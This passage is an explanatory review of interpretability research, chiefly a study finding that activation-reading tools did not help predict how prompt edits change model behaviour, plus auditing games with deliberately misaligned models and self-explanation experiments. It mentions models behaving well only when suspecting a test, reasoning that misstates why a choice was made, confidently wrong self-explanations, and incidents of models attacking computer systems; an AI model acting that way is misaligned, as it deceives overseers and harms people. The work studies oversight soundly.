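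This explanation of Gemma's mistake is causal in Woodward's sense, because it rests on interventions. It also lets a reader predict that other names suggesting a range will cause the same mistake. But it is not mechanistic, because it concerns only the prompt and the output.

CHIVE applies the same procedure to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It samples 30 answers to each prompt, picks out unexpected behavior, and typically tries 10 to 15 edits to investigate each case. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a given edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each edit worth trying.

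### Three tools that provided no help

A predictor's task was to read the conversation and estimate the probability that a claim was true. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether predictions improve when the predictor can also use tools that read the target model's activations. They chose three that had been successful in earlier research:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
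- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a short label such as a topic.

The predictor could call a tool up to five times before answering. The table shows AUC-ROC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

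| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. Allowing more requests did not help, and neither did having another model, Claude Fable 5, search overnight for better instructions for using the tools.

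When given a tool, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 8 to 16 percent of claims, depending on the tool, usually towards expecting the edit to have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones. The tool mostly changed which answer the predictor favored, as did the counterfactuals about drink-driving, which made people more willing to drive.

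To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims. The descriptions almost always included both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior that followed, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6 percent). They contained at least one weaker hint of this causal link for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction based on the conversation improved AUC-ROC by only 0.001, so the hints mostly repeated information already in the conversation.

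In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals video streamers set, without naming a streamer. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default setting of a different tool, and when the investigator changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". The autoencoder's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor had leaned towards the correct answer before using the autoencoder, but then concluded that the default setting didn't matter. The name does belong to a famous streamer, so the descriptions may well have been accurate about what Gemma's activations represented, but they were misleading about why Gemma chose that name.

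These results have several limits, most of which Karvonen and colleagues point out. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool could have done. The study also included only causes that a single edit to the prompt could reveal. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that no such edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Failure on the easier questions is a reason to doubt the tools on the harder ones, but it doesn't prove that they are useless there.

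Newer tools might also do better. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In their evaluations, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the J++ lens.

### Why planted behaviors are easier to find

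The same types of tool have worked well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden habit or secret and an auditor tries to discover it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave auditing agents a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the autoencoder found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents without it.

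Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviors are easier to find because they leave out-of-place traces in the model. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. In the "xqc" case, the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt, so it didn't stand out in this way and was hard to tell apart from all the other parts.

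Some researchers value the tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether older Claude models could have guessed the cause from a description of the behavior alone. In this and three other published cases, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. They conclude that thinking of possible causes is often the easier part, and that researchers have a greater need for tools for determining which one is correct.

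### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their claims as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a certain edit would change its behavior. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models improved substantially on new cases, including conversations from a different source. Their AUC-ROC came within 0.03 of what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the conversation. The skill also carried over to planted cues, which the training had not targeted. In Hase and Potts's experiments, training a model's reasoning on planted cues had not carried over to general edits, so varied training cases may matter.

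In one test with planted cues, a user asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. The model then had to say whether its answer would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. After training, it said yes in 82 percent of the cases where its answer would have changed and 9 percent of those where it would not have. The larger model still nearly always said no, and detected only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

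The models do not seem to have succeeded through introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on claims about themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. But Mayne and colleagues had found that models' explanations of themselves had a small advantage over explanations from other models, so the evidence on whether models have special knowledge of themselves is mixed.

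Open-ended explanations are more useful to an overseer than yes-or-no answers because they can mention a cause the overseer had not thought of. But the Qwen models' ordinary self-explanations did not help any of five language-model predictors judge the claims, which conflicts with the consistent gains that Mayne and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own questions were about mistakes and oddities in open conversation, while Mayne and colleagues' were about classifying similar records. After the Qwen models were trained to write better explanations, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits and effects and were often wrong.

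Written reasoning can have the same fault. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model always chose it, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

### What is active and what is causal

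Huang and colleagues found that information from inside a model improved prediction, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it didn't. The results most likely differ because the studies used different information. Huang and colleagues used variables that they had already shown to control the output, and they tested the effect of those variables again on each new input. Karvonen and colleagues used tools that describe which concepts are active in the model. A concept can be active because it drives the behavior, because it shares a cause with the behavior, or merely because it is relevant to the conversation, so its activity may not explain the behavior.

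The studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a clean test of this idea. Huang and colleagues chose tasks whose mechanisms were at least partly known, and compared the swap test with confidence scores and simple probes. Karvonen and colleagues compared the tools they tested with a strong language model that could read the whole conversation. Huang and colleagues' study provides better evidence on its own, because it tested probes and swaps on the same model and inputs, and the probes usually lost more accuracy when the input distribution shifted.

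Correlational evidence is sometimes enough to predict how a model will behave, so intervening on the model isn't always necessary. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the toy task of classifying brackets as balanced or unbalanced, using examples that fitted more than one rule. They could predict the models' behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs just by observing which parts of the input the models attended to.

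Researchers can also use a description to run a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The natural-language autoencoder's description suggested that the model was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, converted the edited text back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts. This supports the description, though the other half suggests that it captured only part of the plan. An overseer would have better grounds for a prediction with both the description and the result of such a test than with the description alone.

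Some of the largest interpretability teams have given up complete mechanistic explanation as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, which develops Claude, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

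One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so overseers learn less from the reasoning they can read. Another is the need to investigate incidents of model misbehavior, including attacks on real computer systems. These investigations often depend on finding out which features of the situation led the model to act as it did. The predictors in Karvonen and colleagues' study had to answer the same kind of question about much less serious behavior, and the three tools did not help them.
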